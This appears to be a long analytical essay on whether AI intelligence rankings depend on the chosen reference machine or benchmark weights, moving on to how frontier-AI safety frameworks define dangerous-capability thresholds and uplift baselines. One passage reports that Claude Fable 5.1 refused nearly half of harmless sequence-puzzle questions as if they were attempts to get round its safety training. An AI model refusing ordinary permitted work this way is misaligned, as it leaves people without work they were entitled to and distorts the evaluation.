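Under this standard, the score can't rank any two agents that sometimes act differently. Neither agent dominates the other, so each does better in some environment. By Leike and Hutter's mixing lemma, one universal prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment where the first agent does better, and another puts nearly all its weight on one where the second does. The standard was meant to make the choice of machine irrelevant, but it amounts to requiring dominance over all computable environments, which is the literal form of "without a prior".

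A moderate version would accept rankings that hold for every machine in some limited class. This standard is reasonable and could rank some agents, but someone has to define the class. Size, short interpreters and physical cost are better criteria for defining a class than for selecting a single machine, since small disagreements about where the class ends might not affect the rankings.

### What would settle the question

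The case for computability as a natural notion rests on the agreement between independent models of computation. A similar case for a natural reference machine would need several independent criteria that lead to machines with nearly the same weights, without starting from a favourite machine or encoding. Because of Müller's renaming theorem, these criteria would have to use more than the pattern of emulation. Physical resource use is a possible candidate, but nobody has yet derived a unique machine from it.

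The strongest result against a natural reference machine would be a pair of machines that both meet every plausible criterion but rank two ordinary agents in opposite orders, by a clear margin. The theorems about bad priors do not provide such a pair, because they use machines built to favour or penalise particular behaviour.

In practice, no machine needs to be special if all plausible machines rank the agents in the same order. The invariance theorem is too weak to show that they do, so someone would have to calculate the agents' scores on a varied selection of machines, using a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. If the order stayed the same, the choice of machine would matter little for comparing agents. If the order changed among machines not designed to change it, the ranking would depend on the choice of machine, and no one has yet found a basis for that choice in the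 mathematics of computation.

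## How much rankings change in practice when the weights change

A critic who is free to choose the weights can rank almost any agent first. That tells us little about how much rankings change between weights that people chose for other reasons. A few researchers have scored the same systems under several sets of weights, and their results give some idea of how often the rankings differ.

### Random programs as environments

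Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the Legg-Hutter score into a test that a computer can run. Their reference machine uses BF, a tiny language whose eight symbols are instructions to move along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write or loop. They generated programs at random, used each one as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards across them. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the sampling applies the weights without anyone having to find the shortest program for each environment.

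Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. They also ran each program a second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

The comparison covered six agents. The simplest acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action after each observation: Q(0), the more general Q(λ), and HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate. The most elaborate, MC-AIXI, is a computable approximation of AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 turns, scores rose in the order listed here.

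The results stayed much the same through every change Legg and Veness made to the machine. They gave the tape 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, lengthened the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and allowed more computing time. Shorter episodes did change the ranking, because MC-AIXI learns slowly and fell behind, while the other agents kept their relative places. The weight on early versus late reward therefore mattered more here than the details of the machine.

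This is limited evidence for stability because every machine tested was a variant of BF. Legg and Veness call their result "one data point". They say a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules, but they tried neither. Part of the ranking was also nearly guaranteed, because Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ) and Legg and Veness tuned each agent's settings to score well on the test. Q(λ) should therefore do at least as well as Q(0) on any machine.

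### Language models as reference machines

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, José Hernández-Orallo compares machines that differ more. In his test, C-test ONE, an AI system must continue a sequence, and the reference machines are three small language models. A program for these models is a hint in English. A model runs it by reading the hint and the visible part of the sequence, then writing the next terms.

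A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so it can also put a price on a hint. A token with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and the cost of the hint is the sum over its tokens. Hints that the visible terms already make likely are cheap. The difficulty of an item is its Levin complexity,

Kt = min [ c(p) + log₂ τ(p) ], over all hints p that make the machine continue the sequence correctly.

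Here c(p) is the hint's improbability in bits, and τ(p) is the number of tokens in the machine's run. The formula comes from the theory of search. Someone who tried hints in order of probability might need about 2^c attempts of τ steps each, and the base-2 logarithm of the total number of steps is c + log₂ τ.

Counting time also removes the obstacle that makes Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable, which is that some programs may never stop. Once a hint has worked at a total of 40 bits, no hint that runs for more than 2⁴⁰ steps can have a lower total, so the search can cut off any program at that point. In practice the test tries only a few hints per item, so its difficulty figures are upper limits.

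One item interleaves Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, starting "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The 13 visible terms include only four tastes, and the next term is umami. The machine Qwen3-14B wrongly went back to "sweet" when given the hint "basic tastes". The hint "5 basic tastes" takes 31.6 bits, less than one bit more, and with it the machine reached the right answer after 1,184 tokens. Adding log₂ 1,184, which is 10.2, gives the item a difficulty of 41.8 bits. The twelve AI systems tested got the item right in 14 of 36 attempts, and their most common mistake was also going back to "sweet".

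#### From 151 sequences to 51

Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote 151 sequences, each with a rule. Hernández-Orallo then applied three filters:

- A sequence is *valid* if repeated runs of its rule produce the same terms.
- It is *unquestionable* if no rival rule of similar cost fits the visible terms and continues differently. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail, because the next could be c (the nth letter n times) or d (one a, then every letter twice).
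- It is *certified* if the reference machine can produce the continuation from some hint, including an empty one.

The last two filters depend on the machine, so each machine ends up with its own set of items.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid sequences | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| Unquestionable | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| Certified | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| Hardest certified item | 380 bits | 190 bits | 187 bits |
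| Correlation of difficulty with success | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.72 |

The correlations compare ranks, so −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate. The correlation of −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67) is strong for a difficulty scale that uses no test results from the systems it is meant to rank. It isn't much evidence for Levin complexity in particular, because leaving out the time term changes the correlation by only 0.01, and counting the characters in the original rule gives −0.68 on the same items. However, the character count does far worse on the items that the other two machines certified (−0.41 and −0.36).

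Here the machine determines which items enter the test and where they fall on the difficulty scale, rather than weighting them in a sum as in the Legg-Hutter score. A system's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. For the ten systems that also appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the two rankings have a correlation of +0.76.

### Three machines, nearly one order

The published results give the difficulties at which each system's success rate falls to two thirds and to one third. The fitted curves are symmetrical, so the 50% point is halfway between those two difficulties.

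| System | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 160 | 238 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 150 | 221 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143 | 205 | 142 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 140 | 196 | 137 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 140 | 202 | 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 132 | 190 | 134 |
| GPT-5 nano | 110 | 173 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 | 148 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 120 | 78 |
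| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76 | 124 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 27 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9 | 11 | 8 |

Most ranks hold when the weights change. The order under Qwen3-14B correlates at 0.99 with the order under Qwen3-8B and at 0.92 with the order under Phi-4-reasoning. But Claude Haiku 4.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by about 10 bits under Qwen3-14B and trails it by 4 bits under Qwen3-8B and 20 under Phi-4-reasoning. GPT-5.6-sol also loses its clear lead under Phi-4-reasoning, where the top three systems are within about one bit of each other. By these figures, roughly seven of the 66 pairs of systems change order between Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning, and nearly all of those pairs are close together in the ranking.

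The measured abilities change much more than the ranks. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs longer hints. Hernández-Orallo argues that this is only a change of unit, like converting kelvin to the Rankine scale, which also starts at absolute zero. When he fits a straight line between the abilities measured under any two machines, it passes close to the origin. If the scales are proportional, it makes sense to call one system twice as able as another without naming the machine.

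The proportionality holds well on average but less well for particular systems. GPT-5.6-sol has about 1.8 to 2.0 times the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three machines. Its ability is 2.1 times that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under Qwen3-14B but only 1.5 times under Phi-4-reasoning.

#### How independent the comparisons are

The agreement is less impressive because all three machines are used to score the same answers to a common pool of sequences. Only 62 items passed the filters of at least one machine, and 25 of those passed the filters of all three. A system that answers more of these items correctly than its rival will usually rank higher, wherever the machine places the items on the scale.

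The scale also has few items at the top. Qwen3-8B certified nothing harder than 190 bits, so its figures for the six strongest systems lie at or beyond its hardest item and are extrapolations. Only ten items lie above 190 bits under Qwen3-14B, and neither of the other machines certified any of them. Two of these ten seem to measure gaps in Qwen3-14B's knowledge, since their hints had to spell out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest systems solved them in most attempts.

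Choices about how to run and score the test can matter as much. Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly half of the questions, perhaps because they looked like attempts to get round its safety training. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused questions to another Anthropic model, which seems to have supplied about two fifths of the answers listed under Fable's name. Each system had three attempts per item. On the 71 unquestionable items, GPT-5.6-sol leads with an average success rate of 59.2%, against 57.3% for both Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an item counts only when all three attempts are correct, the systems tie at 52.1%.

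Finally, difficulty figures are biased towards the reference machine that produced them. Hernández-Orallo tested Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning on the 28 items that both had certified. Each machine's own difficulty figures predicted its failures better than the other's did. The correlation was 0.18 higher for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 higher for Phi-4-reasoning. For the twelve other systems, the two sets of figures predicted failures about equally well. He concludes that a machine should never be given a test it helped to build.

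### Robustness or a shared human prior?

These results could be read as showing that the choice of machine hardly matters for the ranking. The difficulty of a single item can change drastically between machines. The item about tastes, for example, takes 41.8 bits under Qwen3-14B and 74.9 under Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning could not solve it with any of the hints it tried. Phi-4-reasoning also has a different developer, training data and tokenizer. If the order of twelve systems holds despite these differences between machines, they seem largely to average out, which is the kind of evidence a defender of the Legg-Hutter score would need.

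On the other reading, the machines agree because they learned from much the same human writing. Hernández-Orallo chose language models partly to tie the scale to human culture, and he lists the bias towards English and Western culture as a limitation. For example, the rival rules that Gemini wrote for the item about tastes included one with the four Western tastes and another with the six tastes of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Both continue with "sweet". The test counts "umami" as the only right answer because the rule with five tastes is much simpler on the reference machine. The complexities of these rules might well be different on a machine trained heavily on Ayurvedic texts.

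The same suspicion applies to tests without text. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, point out that ARC, a set of visual puzzles, relies on human conventions such as treating colours as categories. A high score may partly reflect familiarity with them. They propose using small, Sudoku-like grid worlds instead, in which explicit rules forbid certain patterns. Someone still has to choose the rules, and theirs include many familiar from Sudoku.

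A less human prior may give different results. SuperARC, another recent test based on algorithmic complexity, uses mostly binary sequences to keep out cultural knowledge. According to *Artificiality's First Exam*, SuperARC's main finding is that language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly repeat the sequence. This is a competitor's summary, and the question format may explain part of the result. But the finding suggests that systems with very different scores on C-test ONE might score much more similarly on a test without words.

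The shared prior probably explains much of the agreement, because the machines and the systems they rank all learned from similar text. C-test ONE therefore tests robustness only within one family of machines. Scoring the same twelve systems with a machine like BF would directly test whether the agreement depends on that shared prior. If the order held, the case for robustness would be much stronger.

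Someone who wants to know how useful a system is to people may not mind if its optimization power can't be measured without a prior. Müller's renaming argument leaves no purely mathematical reason to prefer one reference machine over another, and many people would accept shared human knowledge as a reason. But the weights are then justified by facts about people, and a system trained on something other than human text could rank low because it lacks the right background rather than ability.

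### Indices built from benchmarks

Most published rankings combine ordinary benchmarks instead of using a reference machine, and the choice of benchmarks plays the role of the prior.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula behind Epoch's Capabilities Index:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, so the paper sets them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty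 of 0 and a slope of 1.

#### The hidden weights

The fit gives some benchmarks more influence than others, even though the formula contains no list of weights. In a fit of this kind, a benchmark influences a model's estimated capability in proportion to how fast the predicted score changes with capability, which is α · s · (1 − s) for a predicted score s. This is 0.25α at 50% but only about 0.02α at 98%. With equal slopes, a benchmark at 50% therefore has about 13 times as much influence on the estimate as one at 98%. The hardest tests, where a model scores near zero, have as little influence as the nearly solved ones.

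Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* presents weighting by difficulty as an advantage, and it does keep the index useful as old tests become too easy. But it also means the index ranks weak and strong models on largely different tests. A benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, whatever the reason. If all current models share a weakness that few users care about, tests of that weakness will count as difficult and may determine how the top models rank.

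The weights also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same. Counting options had the same weakness, since splitting one goal into several raised an agent's measured power. Epoch AI's current list of benchmarks has four entries for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, with an old and a new version of each of two levels. If the versions share most of their questions, those questions may count twice for any model that has both scores.

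The suite also keeps changing. The paper's fit covered 38 benchmarks and 179 models, while the current list has 59 benchmarks and the index covers 264 models. Epoch AI has also added Bayesian modelling, which shows how uncertain each estimate is. A model's position can therefore change even if nobody tests it again.

#### What happens when the suite changes

Epoch's researchers refitted their statistical model 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median estimate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. It doesn't show that the ranking is equally stable, because the best ten models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress.

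Another of their checks compared benchmarks that AI companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ranks wouldn't change if every model gained that amount, but if only one company's models did, they could overtake several rivals. For example, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 were tied at 2.51, and o4-mini was at 2.47.

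Some of the differences between companies are systematic. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in scores. The first is general capability, and the second, called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Changing the weights has little effect on the order of two models that differ greatly in general capability, but the weight on coding can decide the order when their general capability is similar.

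Rankings differ more sharply in other comparisons. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on ARC's puzzles with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the two orders differed markedly. A model that is better at the puzzles is therefore not necessarily the one people prefer. Both are reasonable things to measure, and anyone building an index that includes both has to decide how much each counts.

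A prior can enter in another way when a model has few test results. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of the price of AI services, also estimates one capability number per model from many benchmarks, starting with ten anchor tests. Models with few scores get imprecise estimates, so the study pulls these towards the average for models that first went on sale in the same month. This is a prior in the original Bayesian sense, and usually a sensible one, but it makes an unusually good model with few test results look more ordinary than it is.

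One response is to give up on a single ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Each index weights capabilities by how often the field's real tasks require them. Unlike a flat 25% for each category, these weights have a justification that people can check and dispute. But they can understate the importance of rare tasks, such as helping with an unusual emergency in a hospital that mostly uses the system to summarize notes.

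#### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a chosen success rate. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours, its 50% horizon is two hours. The scale measures difficulty by human time instead of Levin complexity, which makes its human reference point explicit.

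Someone still has to choose the tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that METR's original estimates used a set of software tasks, so progress in law or medicine would not have directly affected them. A task that takes a person a long time, such as checking ten thousand lines for one kind of error, may be easy for a computer. The same model would have a longer time horizon on a suite with many such tasks.

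Horizons and Epoch's index agree fairly well. Epoch's researchers fitted

time horizon = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

to 60% of the models for which they had both figures. On the rest, the formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A gap of 0.2 units, the spread of the ten best models, corresponds to a horizon about twice as long. So two models that look almost level on one scale can look quite different on the other, although the order is the same.

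Single benchmarks predicted horizons less well, with a median of 62%. Results on SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average, even though both tests concern software. This may be partly chance, because so few models took both tests, but it is still a reason not to assume that two tests of "coding" measure the same thing.

### One success rate from two kinds of task

The same problem can arise within a single kind of work. For example, an AI company's research agents might succeed in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involve writing the code that serves models to users, and the company might want one success rate for both.

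| Weight on monitoring | Weight on serving code | Combined success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 30.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 73.6% |

None of these weightings is absurd. A team that runs experiments might use the last, and a team that maintains products the first.

A hypothetical rival succeeds in 60% of the monitoring tasks and 50% of the coding tasks. With equal weights it scores 55% and beats the company's agents, but they lead once monitoring gets more than about 57% of the weight. A second rival succeeds in only 40% of the monitoring tasks and 20% of the coding tasks. The company's agents do better on both, so they lead whatever the weights. Majumdar's warning about small changes in the task distribution therefore applies only to the first comparison, and only if monitoring's weight is near 57%.

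Weights taken from the actual mix of tasks still reflect people's choices, because the mix depends partly on what people expect the agents to do well. If staff went from assigning equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks to assigning nine monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate would rise from 52% to 73.6% without any improvement in the agents.

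## What dangerous-capability thresholds have to fix

If a company misjudges its research agents because the mix of tasks has changed, it loses some time and money. The same mistake is more serious when a test result decides how securely the company must guard a model. A capability threshold makes security depend on test results in this way, so whoever sets one has to say which tasks count and how much success crosses it.

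### Does a safety threshold need a general measure?

A dangerous-capability threshold arguably does not need a measure of a system's overall power, because it concerns whether the system could help cause a particular harm. An account of how that harm would come about, which security specialists call a threat model, already picks out the relevant tasks. If the worry is that unskilled criminals will break into hospital computers, the threshold should depend on the system's skill at breaking into computers rather than its skill at Go.

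*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the steps for assessing cyberattack risk. A developer writes down several risk models, derives proxy tasks from each, decides how to run the tests, and uses the results to argue that the AI system lacks the ability to create an unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind sets its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in a similar way. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it analyses the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it.

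A threat model is still a set of weights on tasks, most of them zero. But facts about attackers and their targets can justify these weights, and other people can check the facts.

The opposing case is that not all harm is "foreseeable". A list of known threats gives no weight to a route that nobody listed. A system that can steer events towards almost any result could presumably also reach bad results that nobody thought of, so a general measure of optimization power looks like a way to cover the gap. The companies know about this gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of the eight claims in its argument about misaligned models.

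The worry is sound, but a general score is a weak remedy because it also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose an index gives 1% of its weight to tasks that resemble the unlisted route. A model that goes from complete failure to complete success on those tasks gains one point, no more than the gap between the top two models on Artificial Analysis' index in June. The new danger will show up clearly in the index only if the model also improves on the other 99%. That often happens, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but not when the ability is unusually narrow.

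A general score works better as a signal that a model needs another review. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, along with facts such as a model's size and origin, to help decide whether a new version has changed enough to need a full assessment. A jump in the score suggests that the old list of routes may be out of date, though it doesn't identify the new route. Rough weights are good enough for this purpose because an unnecessary review does little harm.

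Dominance can help with the opposite question of when a company may skip a review. A new model that does no better than an accepted one on any test is a good candidate for this. Dominance would be a natural criterion for the section on "similarly safe or safer models" in METR's sample framework (2025), though it can't cover tests that nobody ran.

### What the current frameworks specify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

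OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model reaches the High level for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.

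The Critical level for cyberattacks has two alternative conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats. The model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging.

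The EU's Code of Practice offers companies a way to meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, but lets them set the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes the Code as requiring signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify. They must also follow a structured process to look for further risks, according to the institute's *Risk Identification* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but does not have a separate category for automated AI research.

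The table separates four things that each threshold has to fix.

| Threshold | Tasks | Baseline | Resources | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Develop and deploy a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The team no longer needs one of a few hundred leading specialists |
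| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Exploit unknown flaws, or attack well-defended targets in new ways | None | No human help; computing and time unstated | "Many" systems, for the first condition |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Scenarios in which the model assists an attack | Other public models, when judging the remaining risk | Tools and computing that users would probably add | An alert threshold; the general rules give no number |
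| EU Code of Practice | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | "Clear and measurable", but left to the company |

Anthropic's definition is the most complete of these, but it requires only that the team "could" succeed. It doesn't specify how long the team has or how likely success must be, so a team with a 2% chance and a team with an 80% chance would both qualify.

The obvious gap in OpenAI's threshold is that "many" has no number attached. Suppose a model breaks into three of 20 well-defended systems for $1,000 each, and into twelve for $1 million each. Whether it has reached the Critical level depends on the budget as well as on how many systems count as "many". Majumdar would require any capability claim to come with separate limits on computing, memory, time, attempts and tool use. None of the definitions in the table includes all five.

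*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. Its best point is that the High threshold requires a model to automate attacks, but models may make human attackers far more effective before they can replace them. A threshold that covers only what a model does alone will miss this help to attackers.

#### AI research, where the aggregate returns

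Thresholds for AI research come closest to needing a general measure. Anthropic explains that fast progress in AI could bring all the other threats sooner, including ones nobody has listed. These thresholds therefore partly serve as a catch-all for harms missing from the list.

A company reaches Anthropic's threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost, or if the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means achieving two years' progress in one. If effective training compute (the gain from more compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled year.

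Whether "aggregate" progress has doubled again depends on the weights. Suppose that scores for coding and for scientific judgement each used to rise by 10 points a year, and that coding now rises by 30 and judgement by 8. With equal weights, progress is 19 points a year, just short of the 20 needed to double. With 60% of the weight on coding, it is 21.2 points, which crosses the threshold. Progress reaches the threshold when coding has about 55% of the weight.

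The baseline has also needed clarifying. Suppose that progress ran at 10 points a year before AI tools existed, that it would have slowed to 5 without them, and that it stays at 10 with them. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. In July, Anthropic clarified that such a case does not count, because AI might merely keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

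OpenAI's High level for self-improvement uses a more concrete comparison. A model reaches that level if, relative to 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Someone still has to decide how much such an assistant would help, and the answer surely differs between a researcher who mostly writes code and one who mostly thinks about what to try next.

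Events in November showed how much room for judgement these definitions leave. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

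Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. It also makes sense to consider expectations if safeguards take months to build. But to check the decision, a reader needs to know what the forecast was and how strong it had to be to trigger that decision.

### Uplift and the choice of baseline

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how often each group succeeds. The group without the model is the baseline.

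*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the larger trials. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for a virology workflow. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

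The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The completion rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a standard approximation, numbers this small are consistent with anything from the models cutting the completion rate to about a fifth to nearly tripling it. So if a company had set its threshold at a doubling of the completion rate, this trial could not have shown that the models were below it. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

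The choice of baseline can matter as much as the size of the trial. Suppose a team succeeds 30% of the time with a new model.

| What the comparison group may use | Its success rate | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 3.0 | 20 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 12% | 2.5 | 18 points |
| The best other public model today | 25% | 1.2 | 5 points |

All three comparisons answer sensible questions. The first row shows how much difference AI has made altogether, and the last shows how much difference releasing this model would make. Google DeepMind considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that another model probably adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards.

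That reasoning is correct for one release but troubling for a series of them. If each release raises attackers' success rate by 5 percentage points over the best public model, the rate can climb from 10% to 50% in eight releases, although no single release looks important. A fixed baseline, such as the 2023 baseline Anthropic uses or the 2021 baseline OpenAI uses, prevents this. Anthropic may still justify going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, but if that comparison plays a major role, its board and its oversight trust must both approve the decision.

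A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so researchers who want to recreate 2021 conditions for a control group have to take away tools that people use every day. Volunteers who have relied on chatbots for years may also do worse without them than people did in 2021, which would exaggerate the uplift.

A threshold also has to specify whether it uses the ratio or the difference between success rates. An increase from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per 100 attempts, while an increase from 40% to 60% raises the rate by half and adds 20. If the number of attempts stays the same, the difference is the better guide to harm.

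### Three routes to harm

Once a company has a success rate for each route, it still has to combine them. Suppose that a model succeeds on 5%, 20% and 60% of attempts on three routes to the same harm, and that the company's line is 30%. With equal weights the average is

(5% + 20% + 60%) / 3 ≈ 28%,

so the model passes. A rule that looks only at the worst route finds 60%, and the model fails.

As with benchmarks, splitting a route changes its weight in the average. If someone describes the last route as two routes, each with a 60% success rate, the average of the four becomes 36% and the same model fails. The worst-route rule gives the same result either way, but relabelling can still affect it. For example, the 60% might be an average of 90% against small firms and 30% against large ones, and splitting the route would then raise the worst result to 90%.

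A compromise is to agree on a set of plausible weights and fail the model if any of them puts it over the line. Suppose everyone accepts that each route deserves at least 20% of the weight. The least favourable choice puts the remaining 40% on the last route as well, which gives

0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 41%.

The next table compares this model, X, with two others.

| Model | Success on the three routes | Equal weights | Highest plausible average | Worst route |
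|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5%, 20%, 60% | 28% | 41% | 60% |
| Y | 10%, 15%, 40% | 22% | 29% | 40% |
| Z | 35%, 35%, 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

What attackers would actually do determines which rule makes the fewest mistakes. A model counts as dangerous here if attackers' overall success rate would exceed 30%. A rule can make a mistake by failing a safe model (a false alarm) or passing a dangerous one (a miss).

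| How attackers divide their attempts | Equal weights | Plausible weights | Worst route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | No errors | False alarm on X | False alarms on X and Y |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | Misses X | No errors | False alarm on Y |
| All on the last route | Misses X and Y | Misses Y | No errors |

If the success rates are accurate, the rule with plausible weights never misses a dangerous model as long as the set includes the true weights, and the worst-route rule never misses one as long as the list includes the true routes. The worst-route rule is therefore the natural choice for guarding against a determined attacker, who will find the route where the model helps most and take it. It suits accidents less well, because nobody is choosing the route.

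The worst-route rule has two further problems. It treats all routes as equally harmful, so a company would need a lower line for a route that could kill millions than for one that could kill dozens. It is also more likely to give a high result by chance when there are many routes. If 20 routes each have a true success rate of 20% and each gets 50 independent test attempts, any one route has about a 3% chance of showing more than 30% by luck, but the chance that at least one does is about 47%. With 200 attempts per route, that 47% falls below 1%.

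How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Stronger safeguards are worthwhile if p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act whenever the probability of danger, p, is above about 1%. This is a good reason to be cautious, but p is a prior in the ordinary sense, and testing the model cannot fully determine it.

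### From test tasks to real use

All these calculations assume that a test gives the success rate an attacker would get. One reason it may not is that attackers can try again. If failure costs nothing and the attempts are independent, a route with a 5% success rate succeeds at least once in 50 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The route that looked safest in the example could then be very dangerous. The 60% route might be less dangerous if the first failure gets the attacker arrested. So a success rate per attempt is not very informative unless we also specify how many attempts an attacker can make.

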